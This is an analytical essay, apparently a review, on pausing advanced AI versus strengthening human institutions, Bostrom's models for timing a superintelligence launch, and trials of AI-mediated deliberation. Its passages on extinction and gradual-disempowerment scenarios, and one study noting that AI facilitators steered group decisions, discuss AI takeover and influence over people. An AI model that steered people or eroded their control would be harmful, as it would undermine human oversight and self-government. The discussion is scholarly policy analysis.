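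The statement is less restrictive than Aguirre's proposal, because it would allow AGI that fell short of superintelligence. It also has no programme for improving human reasoning. But both of its conditions for lifting the prohibition depend on collective judgement. Institutions would have to decide whether scientists really agreed, and whether the public had understood the question or just grown tired of it. If they judged badly, the prohibition could end too early or continue long after it had stopped making sense.

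### Losing control without a revolt

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that kills people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if each AI did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve ordinary people more because they can't run without people's work than because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. American companies make what households want because consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Households have money to spend because about 60 per cent of GDP goes to paying for labour, a share that has barely moved in a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and to avoid pushing them too far, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

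Suppose AI then does most of this work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge falls behind its rivals. Companies and countries therefore replace people even if hardly anyone likes the result. As wages shrink, people matter less as customers. The state taxes AI companies instead of workers and can police the streets with machines. Elections may continue, but a government has much less to lose by ignoring them.

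Culture could drift in the same way. A belief that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

Fixing one part of this problem can make another part worse. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still afford to eat, but they now depend on a state that doesn't need them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use.

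The best real comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place first. But Norway still needed its people's work and taxes, so it never faced the full problem.

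Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and fight back, so a forecast with no serious opposition is unlikely to come true. This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth slide, especially in the early stages, when strikes and elections can still hurt the people they target. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to object, but think that the growing wealth of AI companies will buy influence over politics and culture, and that surveillance could eventually stop protests before they start.

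If governments have listened to citizens partly out of need, good reasoning isn't enough to keep people in charge. In that case, institutions should gain legal powers while people still have bargaining power, before AI takes over the work.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, along with forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, which estimate what would happen if a government chose a particular policy. They also suggest limiting AI's influence, though they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They say that nobody, including them, has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

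### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer pause for thought, called the *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from destruction, then work out what it wants from the future before doing anything it couldn't undo. Ordinary life would go on, but people would postpone steps such as creating minds that could displace them or settling other star systems under rules that nobody could later change.

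Aguirre wants something similar for AGI. He accepts that people might one day decide to let machines run the world, if they became convinced that the machines would do it better and treat humans well. But he thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision, with much better science than it has now. The advantage of waiting is that society could still choose either option later.

Waiting has drawbacks, however, and Bostrom's argument about the harm of delay belongs to the case against a halt. Somebody would also have to restrain anyone who didn't want to wait. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays that shares the worry about AI making people economically unnecessary, warns that emergency controls after a catastrophe would centralise power and open the way to authoritarian rule. Collective reflection under such a government might well reach the conclusions the government preferred. It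 would also be hard to tell whether a century of discussion had made people wiser or just more alike, because we have no independent way to check what humanity should want.

### Would people use the time?

Nearly everyone who favours a halt assumes that people would do something useful with it. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and not very encouraging.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated Covid as a practice run for AI. He saw little hope that governments would restrain a far more profitable technology if a pandemic couldn't persuade them to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". One reply pointed out that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill. *What convincing warning shot could help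 prevent extinction* expresses similar doubt that a ten-year pause on AI would help, given that governments haven't prepared for the next Covid.

Others disagreed with Soares. One commenter had found pandemic policy in Britain easy to influence. Another listed cases where governments acted on a warning, including the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. On LessWrong, where Soares posted the essay as So8res (2022), Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can fail at one task and still manage a harder one, so Covid is only one example.

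Soares's own test case was dangerous gain-of-function research, and the United States has since acted on it. Wain-Hobson reports in the campaign newsletter *Caring, the problem within* that President Trump issued an executive order against such research after 13 years of effort, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. Soares's forecast of "approximately nothing" was therefore too pessimistic, but taking 13 years to get one country to act is far too slow for AI, which changes every few months.

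Unlike a halt to AI, Y2K had a deadline everyone knew and a repair engineers understood, and organisations that ignored the problem expected their own computers to fail. Supporters of a halt would need to supply a deadline and an agreed repair by saying what they wanted to achieve in the first five years and how anyone could check.

Institutions have a better record over longer periods. *Institutional intelligence beats individual intelligence*, an informal note, observes that people went from living in families and tribes to coordinating whole nations through law, markets and companies. The note shares the worry that humanity's power exceeds its wisdom, but it recommends better institutions instead of more intelligent individuals, the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. The institutional improvements it describes took centuries, though, with many wars along the way.

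One reply from supporters of a halt is that, if AI is as deadly as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ten-year ban would prevent it from killing everyone during that decade, even if human judgement didn't improve. This argument holds only while the ban works.

The more hopeful reply is that gains in judgement build on each other, because each one makes the next bad gamble less likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a civilisation takes one great gamble every decade, with a 10 per cent chance of ruin each time. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, and it is almost certain to fail eventually. If it learns enough each decade to cut the risk of the next gamble by a fifth, its chance of lasting a century rises to 63 per cent, and its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 60 per cent.

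Small improvements would therefore make a large difference, as long as they continued. But if new technology also made each gamble a quarter more dangerous than the last, it would exactly cancel the gains, and the chance would fall back to 35 per cent. A halt could help by holding back the fastest-growing danger while judgement improved, but only if people worked on improving it.

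## The case that human groups cannot take the place of advanced AI

People who delay or abandon advanced AI give up whatever it would have done for them, unless their institutions can do it instead. Nick Bostrom has given two reasons to doubt that they can. He argued in 2014 that minds running on computers could become far more intelligent than biological ones, and in 2026 he calculated what people already alive might lose from a delay.

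### Why organisation goes only so far

Bostrom's 2014 book describes two forms of superintelligence besides the collective one. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can. For example, a million chimpanzees couldn't write a contract, however well organised they were.

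Better institutions directly improve only the collective form, and they help most with work that people can divide up and do at the same time. In an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Looking up a fact online, an example in *Superintelligence 5*, is harder to divide. One person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. Large organisations are also slow to think. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react at once, but the company may have taken months or years to work out its procedures for theft.

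Small groups do often beat individuals. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the objection usually came from someone other than the person who had made the suggestion. But in a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. People clearly catch one another's mistakes, but this ability falls far short of doing what no person could do.

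A comment on the same article proposes a stricter test of whether an outsider can see a better way for the group to reach its goals. When a top chess program makes an odd move, even a grandmaster should assume that the move is good. Nobody trusts companies' decisions that much, and a company's share price often jumps when it sacks a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. Share prices come closer to passing the test, because investors rarely spot large, predictable errors in them, but nobody knows how to use a stock market to design a nuclear power station.

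Bostrom thought organisations would keep improving gradually, but he expected machines to improve much more. Computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster, and a computer can hold far more components than a skull can hold neurons. He also thought each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. A good enough human collective could therefore produce all three, but it would do so by inventing AI or redesigning people's brains, not through better institutions alone.

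Some members of the reading group on Bostrom's book were more hopeful about better organisation. One had used four lists of major advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, and thought that fixing it would have results similar to a sudden leap in AI. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the problems had become harder. The first graphene paper, which won a Nobel Prize, involved making a sheet and attaching a few wires to it. Later experiments needed several perfect layers, stacked without touching in the wrong places. He added that if extra scientists contribute nothing, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace, which he doubted. Nobody in the discussion could separate the two causes, but if harder problems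 explain much of the decline, reorganising science would reverse only part of it.

### Machines can form groups too

So far the comparison has been between a group of people and a single machine, but AI agents can also work in groups, where they have some large advantages over people.

If someone found a better way to divide a research problem, check the pieces and put them back together, a university would have to hire people, train them and persuade them to change their habits. An AI company could add the method to its software and run it on thousands of agents the same day. In *From AGI to ASI*, researchers at Google DeepMind point out that people can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, pause it, restart it and pass one copy's experience to the others. A company could train one specialist and run as many copies as it needed. The researchers also expect AI to benefit "disproportionately"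 from faster computers, although people would benefit too.

They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. If that continued for ten years, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. Almost anyone could then afford runs like the one that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, or the one that translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. Citizens' assemblies can't become cheaper nearly that fast, because their members still need time to read, talk and sleep.

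The same researchers would call a system superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and worked perhaps ten times faster. Such a system would replace whole research fields. They don't claim that anyone has built one, and they say progress could still stall.

This argument works best when the agents' work is easy to check. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than one copy's answer. People bring different experiences and information to a problem, and they make different mistakes. Some advances in human organisation also have no obvious use among AI agents. The secret ballot, for example, protects voters from employers and landlords who might punish them for their choice.

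How much the argument matters also depends on the version of the proposal. If funders shift money to institutions while AI labs keep working, the labs can copy whatever the institutions learn about organising minds, and may gain more from it than the institutions do. A successful halt would prevent this, because the labs would not have the advanced agents that could use those lessons. But people would also lose whatever benefits those agents might have brought, which is the subject of Bostrom's more recent argument.

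### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will soon do so. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying superintelligence avoids one risk by accepting another.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance stays constant at m, people live for another 1/m years on average. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after, and let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Then:

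- without superintelligence, people can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years;
- with an immediate launch, they can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁.

The launch gives them more if

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. For life after a launch, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If life is no better than before, a launch would increase people's expected years of life as long as its chance of killing them all was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

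If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if those years were twice as good. The highest figure therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* argues that this is unlikely to happen quickly, because biology has no simple laws that would let anyone simulate a human body. But even a third is a far higher risk than most people would expect such a calculation to allow.

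People could also launch later, after safety research had made AI less dangerous. In Bostrom's next model, research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For example, if research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to 19 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years. Until then, a year of research saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths.

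| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. If research is fast, the work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing.

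These results depend on how people value the future. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year, launching now is best under the basic model. Someone who values each future year 3 per cent less than the one before should wait 29 years. But if that person also expects life after the launch to be twice as good, they should launch now. All three views are reasonable, so the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for setting a launch date.

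Bostrom also thinks safety research will go much faster once researchers have an AGI to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20 per cent. If people could control the pace, their best plan would be to get AGI immediately and hold it back for about 16 months before launching it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is almost the opposite of halting development before AGI, which would use up years when safety research was slower. The plan also depends on a company being able to contain a finished AGI while studying it, and being willing to wait.

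Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do harm. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so AI could leap ahead once the pause ended. If the pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. But he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

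### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* observes that the answer depends heavily on how much someone cares about people who don't exist yet. If the future could hold a thousand times as many people as are alive today, and their lives matter equally, then cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten times the present population. The loss from a ten-year wait would be less than a quarter of the present population. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on a view like this, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

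He has defended the narrower view as one part of a more complicated ethics, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that a full answer would have to include other important factors. The view describes something many people care about, which is whether they and their families will live, but it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to risk the species.

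In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then disown the conclusion, and he worries that politicians will take the argument literally. He also objects that Bostrom counts years of life and largely ignores what people want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in exchange for a thousand-year life, and would find the question absurd. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but expects old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents to roughly cancel out. That leaves out anyone who wants humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

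Häggström also says that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon asks the patient before operating, while here a few people would decide for everyone on Earth. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. But a long halt needs consent too, since people who might have lived would die while they waited, and the old and the sick would lose most. Häggström also points out that, under the model, an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice even at a 95 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the basic model, that happens only if waiting never makes AI any safer.

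Other critics say that Bostrom treats superintelligence and no progress as the only options. He does consider the possibility that ordinary medicine could greatly reduce death rates, and he accepts that people would then have less reason to hurry. But he never estimates how likely this is, though he examines the pace of safety research in great detail. His main results assume that death rates stay the same until superintelligence is launched. Some critics also suggest preserving the brains of people who die during a delay, in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods already work, but notes that hardly anyone uses them.

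The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. If a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, they would have more to lose than their remaining 40 years, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

### What better institutions would change

Better institutions could lower the death rate, through better public health and fewer wars, or help researchers make AI safe sooner. Bostrom's basic formula gives a rough estimate of how much each would matter. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The last column below shows the chance that an average person survives both the wait and the launch.

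| Death rate during the delay | Share of risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 55% |
| As now | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| Half | 5% | 19.4 years | 18% | 64% |
| Half | 10% | 15.3 years | 10% | 74% |

An immediate launch would give everyone a 50 per cent chance, so waiting without better institutions helps only a little. Doubling the pace of safety research hardly changes the wait but makes the launch much safer. Halving the death rate more than doubles how long people can reasonably wait.

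Halving the death rate would mean about 85,000 fewer deaths a day. Most people die of age-related or other medical conditions, so better committees wouldn't achieve that without large medical advances. Faster safety research is a more believable goal. Institutions could help by finding errors in safety claims, directing money to neglected problems and making it easier for employees to report danger. But the doubling in the table is only an assumption, and nobody has shown that institutions could achieve it.

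Bostrom gets a similar result from his more detailed model. If AGI were available now with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause in one scenario would be 1.3 years. If death rates also fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years for someone who discounted the future half as steeply. But AI less advanced than AGI might raise death rates, for example by spreading biological weapons or helping to start a war, and that would shorten the best pause.

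In every row of the table, people still launch superintelligence in the end. In this model, institutions could replace it only if they lowered death rates and improved life as much as superintelligence could. Smaller improvements would change only when people should launch it and how safe it is at that point. This is a problem for anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions and wants a permanent substitute, but not for supporters of a temporary halt.

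### Humanity's near-disasters

Another argument against relying on human groups applies even if AI turns out to be less useful than Bostrom expects. Some critics think humanity is worse than a sensible individual at setting priorities, following a long plan and agreeing on the truth about subjects that make people angry, even though it knows far more than any one person and can build rockets that nobody fully understands. They point out that humanity came close to nuclear war and is now building AI that it may not be able to control. They argue that a handful of unusually sensible people on a desert island would easily avoid both dangers, even with all the same weapons and computers.

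The Cold War offers some support for the claim that human groups cannot take the place of advanced AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Soviet Union had spent years building the system, but that night it depended on his judgment.

But the people on the island have an easier problem, because they are few, can talk to one another every day, and have no rival island. The American and Soviet governments knew that a nuclear war would be a disaster, but each kept its weapons partly because it feared the other's. If the sensible islanders split into two armed camps, they might well do the same. They would then need a way to check each other's promises, which a better institution could provide.

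Large groups have also carried out some long plans well, even through changes of government. An international vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox by 1980, and governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 went on to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Stopping advanced AI would be harder. Countries had an effective vaccine for smallpox and could find substitutes for the chemicals, and neither effort required them to give up something as valuable as AI might be.

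Humanity's poor record also counts against building superintelligence, because companies and governments would have to decide when it was safe enough to launch, and they are the same sort of groups that the critics distrust. The critics can answer that these groups would need to get only one decision right, after which a well-made superintelligence could help with the rest. But Bostrom's model shows how difficult that decision would be. Someone would have to estimate the risk, judge how quickly it was falling and hold back a very profitable product until the right moment, while competitors worked on their own.

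## The case for using AI to strengthen human reasoning

Companies and governments could better judge when an AI was safe enough to launch if they forecast more accurately, checked claims faster and made agreements that their rivals trusted. Some researchers think AI can already help with all of this. They see no need to choose between AI and human reasoning, because people can use AI to reason better.

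### The programme and its deadline

Supporters call the programme *AI for human reasoning*. The chief executive of Elicit, a company whose AI tools search and summarise scientific papers, set out the programme's aims in an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* The programme would use AI to explore possible futures, settle what is true, advise decision-makers, negotiate agreements and oversee those in power. The chief executive called this "not a dream about superintelligence", since developers can build many of the tools with existing AI.

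Some of the tools would "raise the floor" by helping everyone reason a little better, for example by adding context to misleading posts. Others would "raise the ceiling" by doing what no analyst can do now, such as working through thousands of ways a political crisis might unfold.

According to the talk, once AI can do most AI research, people may have only six to twelve months before superintelligence arrives, so the tools need to be in wide use by then. Getting people to adopt them may therefore matter more than building them. Although Elicit sells such tools, its chief executive invited the audience to ask whether they would appear anyway as AI improved. Some surely will, but tools that tell people unwelcome things about themselves are less likely to, because companies earn more from products that people enjoy using.

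### Societal uplift before alignment

A forum post, *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, argues that improving society's reasoning may deserve a higher priority than technical alignment. Hardly anyone wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, it will probably be because they misunderstood the danger, failed to cooperate or lost control of their institutions. A civilisation that was good enough at understanding dangers, cooperating and controlling its institutions could avoid most disasters of its own making. It could also put off solving alignment for as long as necessary by agreeing not to build anything it couldn't control.

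One commenter objected that people might fail to discover a crucial fact in time, which better cooperation wouldn't fix. According to the post itself, some people would knowingly gamble on superintelligence to save their families from disease. Bostrom's calculation suggests this gamble can be rational for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Better reasoning might make these people more confident in their choice.

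Another worry is that the tools could produce a few well-organised factions that fight one another, each peaceful internally but wrong about something important. A group can coordinate well and still harm outsiders, as cartels do.

The internet is a discouraging precedent because it has helped people coordinate far less than someone in 1980 would have expected. A commenter who went online in the early 1990s remembered a cooperative place where reputation mattered, and blamed the later decline on platforms that learned to profit from rage. The post's author replied that the heads of AI labs are at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, so they have more reason to steer their technology well. But the labs also compete for users, as the social media companies did.

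### Two of Forethought's designs

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that could make public information more trustworthy, including one that would flag misleading rhetoric, one that would test AI systems for bias and flattery, and one that would trace claims back to their evidence.

*Community notes for everything* would extend a feature of X to other web pages. On X, readers write notes on misleading posts, and the platform shows the notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. In Forethought's version, an AI would draft a note for any web page that needed one, and a second model would predict whether a broad range of that page's readers would find it helpful. If so, the browser would display the note. Readers' ratings would then correct the predictions. For example, a news story blaming a data centre for a town's bad water might carry a note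 explaining that farm pollution was the cause.

Forethought estimates the cost at one to ten cents for a short post, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. AI already writes some notes on X. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86 per cent growth in the number of notes that X showed widely, and most of their successful notes were on posts where no person had proposed one. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13 per cent of one AI writer's notes earned a helpful rating, against 18 per cent of people's notes, but raters rejected fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful (1 per cent against 4). The AI's notes received fewer ratings because of a timing disadvantage, so its lower share of helpful ratings may understate its ability.

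People did all the rating in both cases. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour, in which AI may write notes but only people decide which ones appear. Forethought's design would weaken that check by showing some notes before anyone had rated them. Elicit's chief executive would also automate the voting, so readers would see whatever a model predicted they would accept. The results from X therefore support only the design in which people do the rating.

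*Reliability tracking* would score public figures on what they have said. The software would:

1. collect a person's public statements;
2. pick out factual claims, predictions and promises;
3. compare the claims with original sources, the predictions with events and the promises with what the person did;
4. give a separate score for each kind of statement, with the evidence behind it.

Pundits who make bold, wrong predictions usually face no consequences today. They would have a reason to be more careful if every reader could see their track record. Forethought thinks societies can settle into honest or dishonest habits. A lie stands out and harms the liar when most people tell the truth, but few people bother to expose lies when lying is common. Making claims easier to check might push a society towards honest habits.

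A full assessment of one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The harder problems are social. Careful people could score well by saying only dull things, while others could delete old mistakes or sue. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the scores and perhaps set up rival trackers. If two trackers gave a politician opposite ratings, voters could just pick the one they liked. Open methods would help only the minority who check them. Forethought therefore suggests starting with customers who lose money when they are wrong, such as investors who trade on companies' statements.

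### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a broader programme in 2023 called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for judging what is true. He also wants the defences to be decentralised, so that people can be safe without giving one government or company control over everything. Community Notes fits the idea well, and one of its founding engineers is listed as a speaker at a "d/acc Discovery Day" (Devcon, *Jay Baxter*).

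Defensive acceleration is compatible with some restraint. In 2025 Buterin suggested that governments might need a way to sharply cut the world's AI computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

It is often hard to tell in advance which side a technology will help. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them before they are fixed. Reasoning tools have the same problem, because a model that predicts which wording both sides of a dispute will accept could help a mediator or a propagandist.

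### A society of people and machines

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas think powerful AI will be social. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of group, not from better individual brains. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing and bureaucracy produced systems that nobody inside them fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing how they served the wider economy. The three expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

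Their main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to similar models not trained to reason, and had another AI label what the models wrote as they worked. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, wrote and answered its own questions 35 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart and changed perspective 21 points more often, even after the researchers allowed for the length of its reasoning. On one chemistry problem, it repeatedly objected to its own steps, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

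Kim and colleagues also tested whether this conversational style causes better reasoning. When they strengthened a feature linked to expressing surprise in conversation inside a smaller model, the model's accuracy rose. Small models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training.

This is good evidence that argument helps a model reason, but weak evidence that the argument has to include people, because a model that can debate usefully with itself has less need of anyone else. The case for keeping people involved rests on a separate political argument, that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas therefore want institutions in which AI systems with different duties check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software.

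They also warn that people who fear a single giant mind may design policies against something that never exists. But they expect most minds in the society they describe to be artificial. That is close to the world Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people gradually lose influence even though no single machine takes over.

### Reverse alignment

In July 2026 Weyl, Evans and Chris White, who leads a research lab at Microsoft, published an essay in Noema with the support of a wider coalition. They observe that researchers have detailed plans for aligning AI with human values but few for preparing society for AI. They call the second task *reverse alignment*, which means redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance so that people can use AI safely and share its benefits.

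Proponents of using AI to strengthen human reasoning expect three kinds of failure without it. Companies would reorganise work faster than employees could retrain. AI would produce documents and decisions faster than anyone could check them. Governments would become better at watching people before courts and appeals could restrain that surveillance.

The proposed remedies cover twelve areas. For example, people would be able to prove online that they are human without giving their names. Organisations like those that collect music royalties would pay the people whose data trains AI. Legislatures would rebuild in-house expertise of the kind the US Congress lost when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

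Weyl and Evans also signed *How AI Fails Us* in 2021, when they thought the labs had the wrong goal and wanted to shift resources away from advanced AI. The stated aim of their new essay is "not to temper enthusiasm for what AI can do". They now expect powerful AI to arrive anyway, attribute the danger to unprepared institutions, and want to develop advanced AI alongside collective human reasoning. Both texts discuss Taiwan's digital democracy and payment for data.

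The change makes sense after the 2021 paper's predictions about AI's usefulness failed. Weyl already worked at Microsoft when he signed that paper, so his job alone may not explain his change of view, although the new essay suits Microsoft and Google, where its three main authors do research.

RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* describes a meeting that August at which Weyl called present social investment in adapting to AI "minimal". But like the 2021 paper, the essay sets no budget and doesn't rank its priorities. The historical changes it cites were also slow. The countries at Bretton Woods, for instance, built new financial institutions only after a depression and two world wars. Some people at the meeting didn't want an AI-based answer and preferred local organising that needs no advanced computing.

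### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of AI as an aid to public discussion is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in Britain, mostly volunteers from an online research platform. Small groups, usually of five, discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but their members never spoke to one another directly:

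1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible statements for the group.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election chose the best ones.
4. The members ranked these and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revised the statement, and the members voted again.

The researchers compared the machine with people by picking one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator. These members were trained and offered a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs and the comparison left out the round of criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional.

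Groups also became less divided. On average, the gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. But views also converged when a human mediator wrote the preferred statement, so the procedure may have contributed as much as the AI.

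The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of their groups, and their opinions received 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in those written after the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues then ran three weekly one-hour sessions with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The experiment measured agreement, not whether the groups' views were accurate. The sessions had no expert witnesses and the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on something false.

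Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that a machine built to maximise consensus may undermine the free discussion Habermas cared about. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

### Later trials

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave groups of three a task with a right answer, which was to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member knew some facts that the others knew and some that they didn't, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. They could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that hadn't been told the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members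 and argued the other side when people agreed too quickly.

Of the groups without the AI, 33 per cent succeeded (15 of 46), compared with 57 per cent of those with it (52 of 92). The success rate was the same whether the AI wrote to members privately or to the whole group. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 in groups without one.

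A group counted as successful only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the AI also made unanimous votes much more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last doubter rather than from identifying the best candidate. The comparison groups had no facilitator, so a competent human chair might have done as well.

A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly improve consensus and left participation as unequal as before, but it measurably steered the results. Participants still preferred having it, so people's satisfaction with an AI facilitator is poor evidence that it is helping.

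Many people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Those who do join still have to read and write, so *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention limits these systems however fast the AI becomes. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people who never hear the other side have no chance to change their minds.

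### Shared errors, persuasion and lost skill

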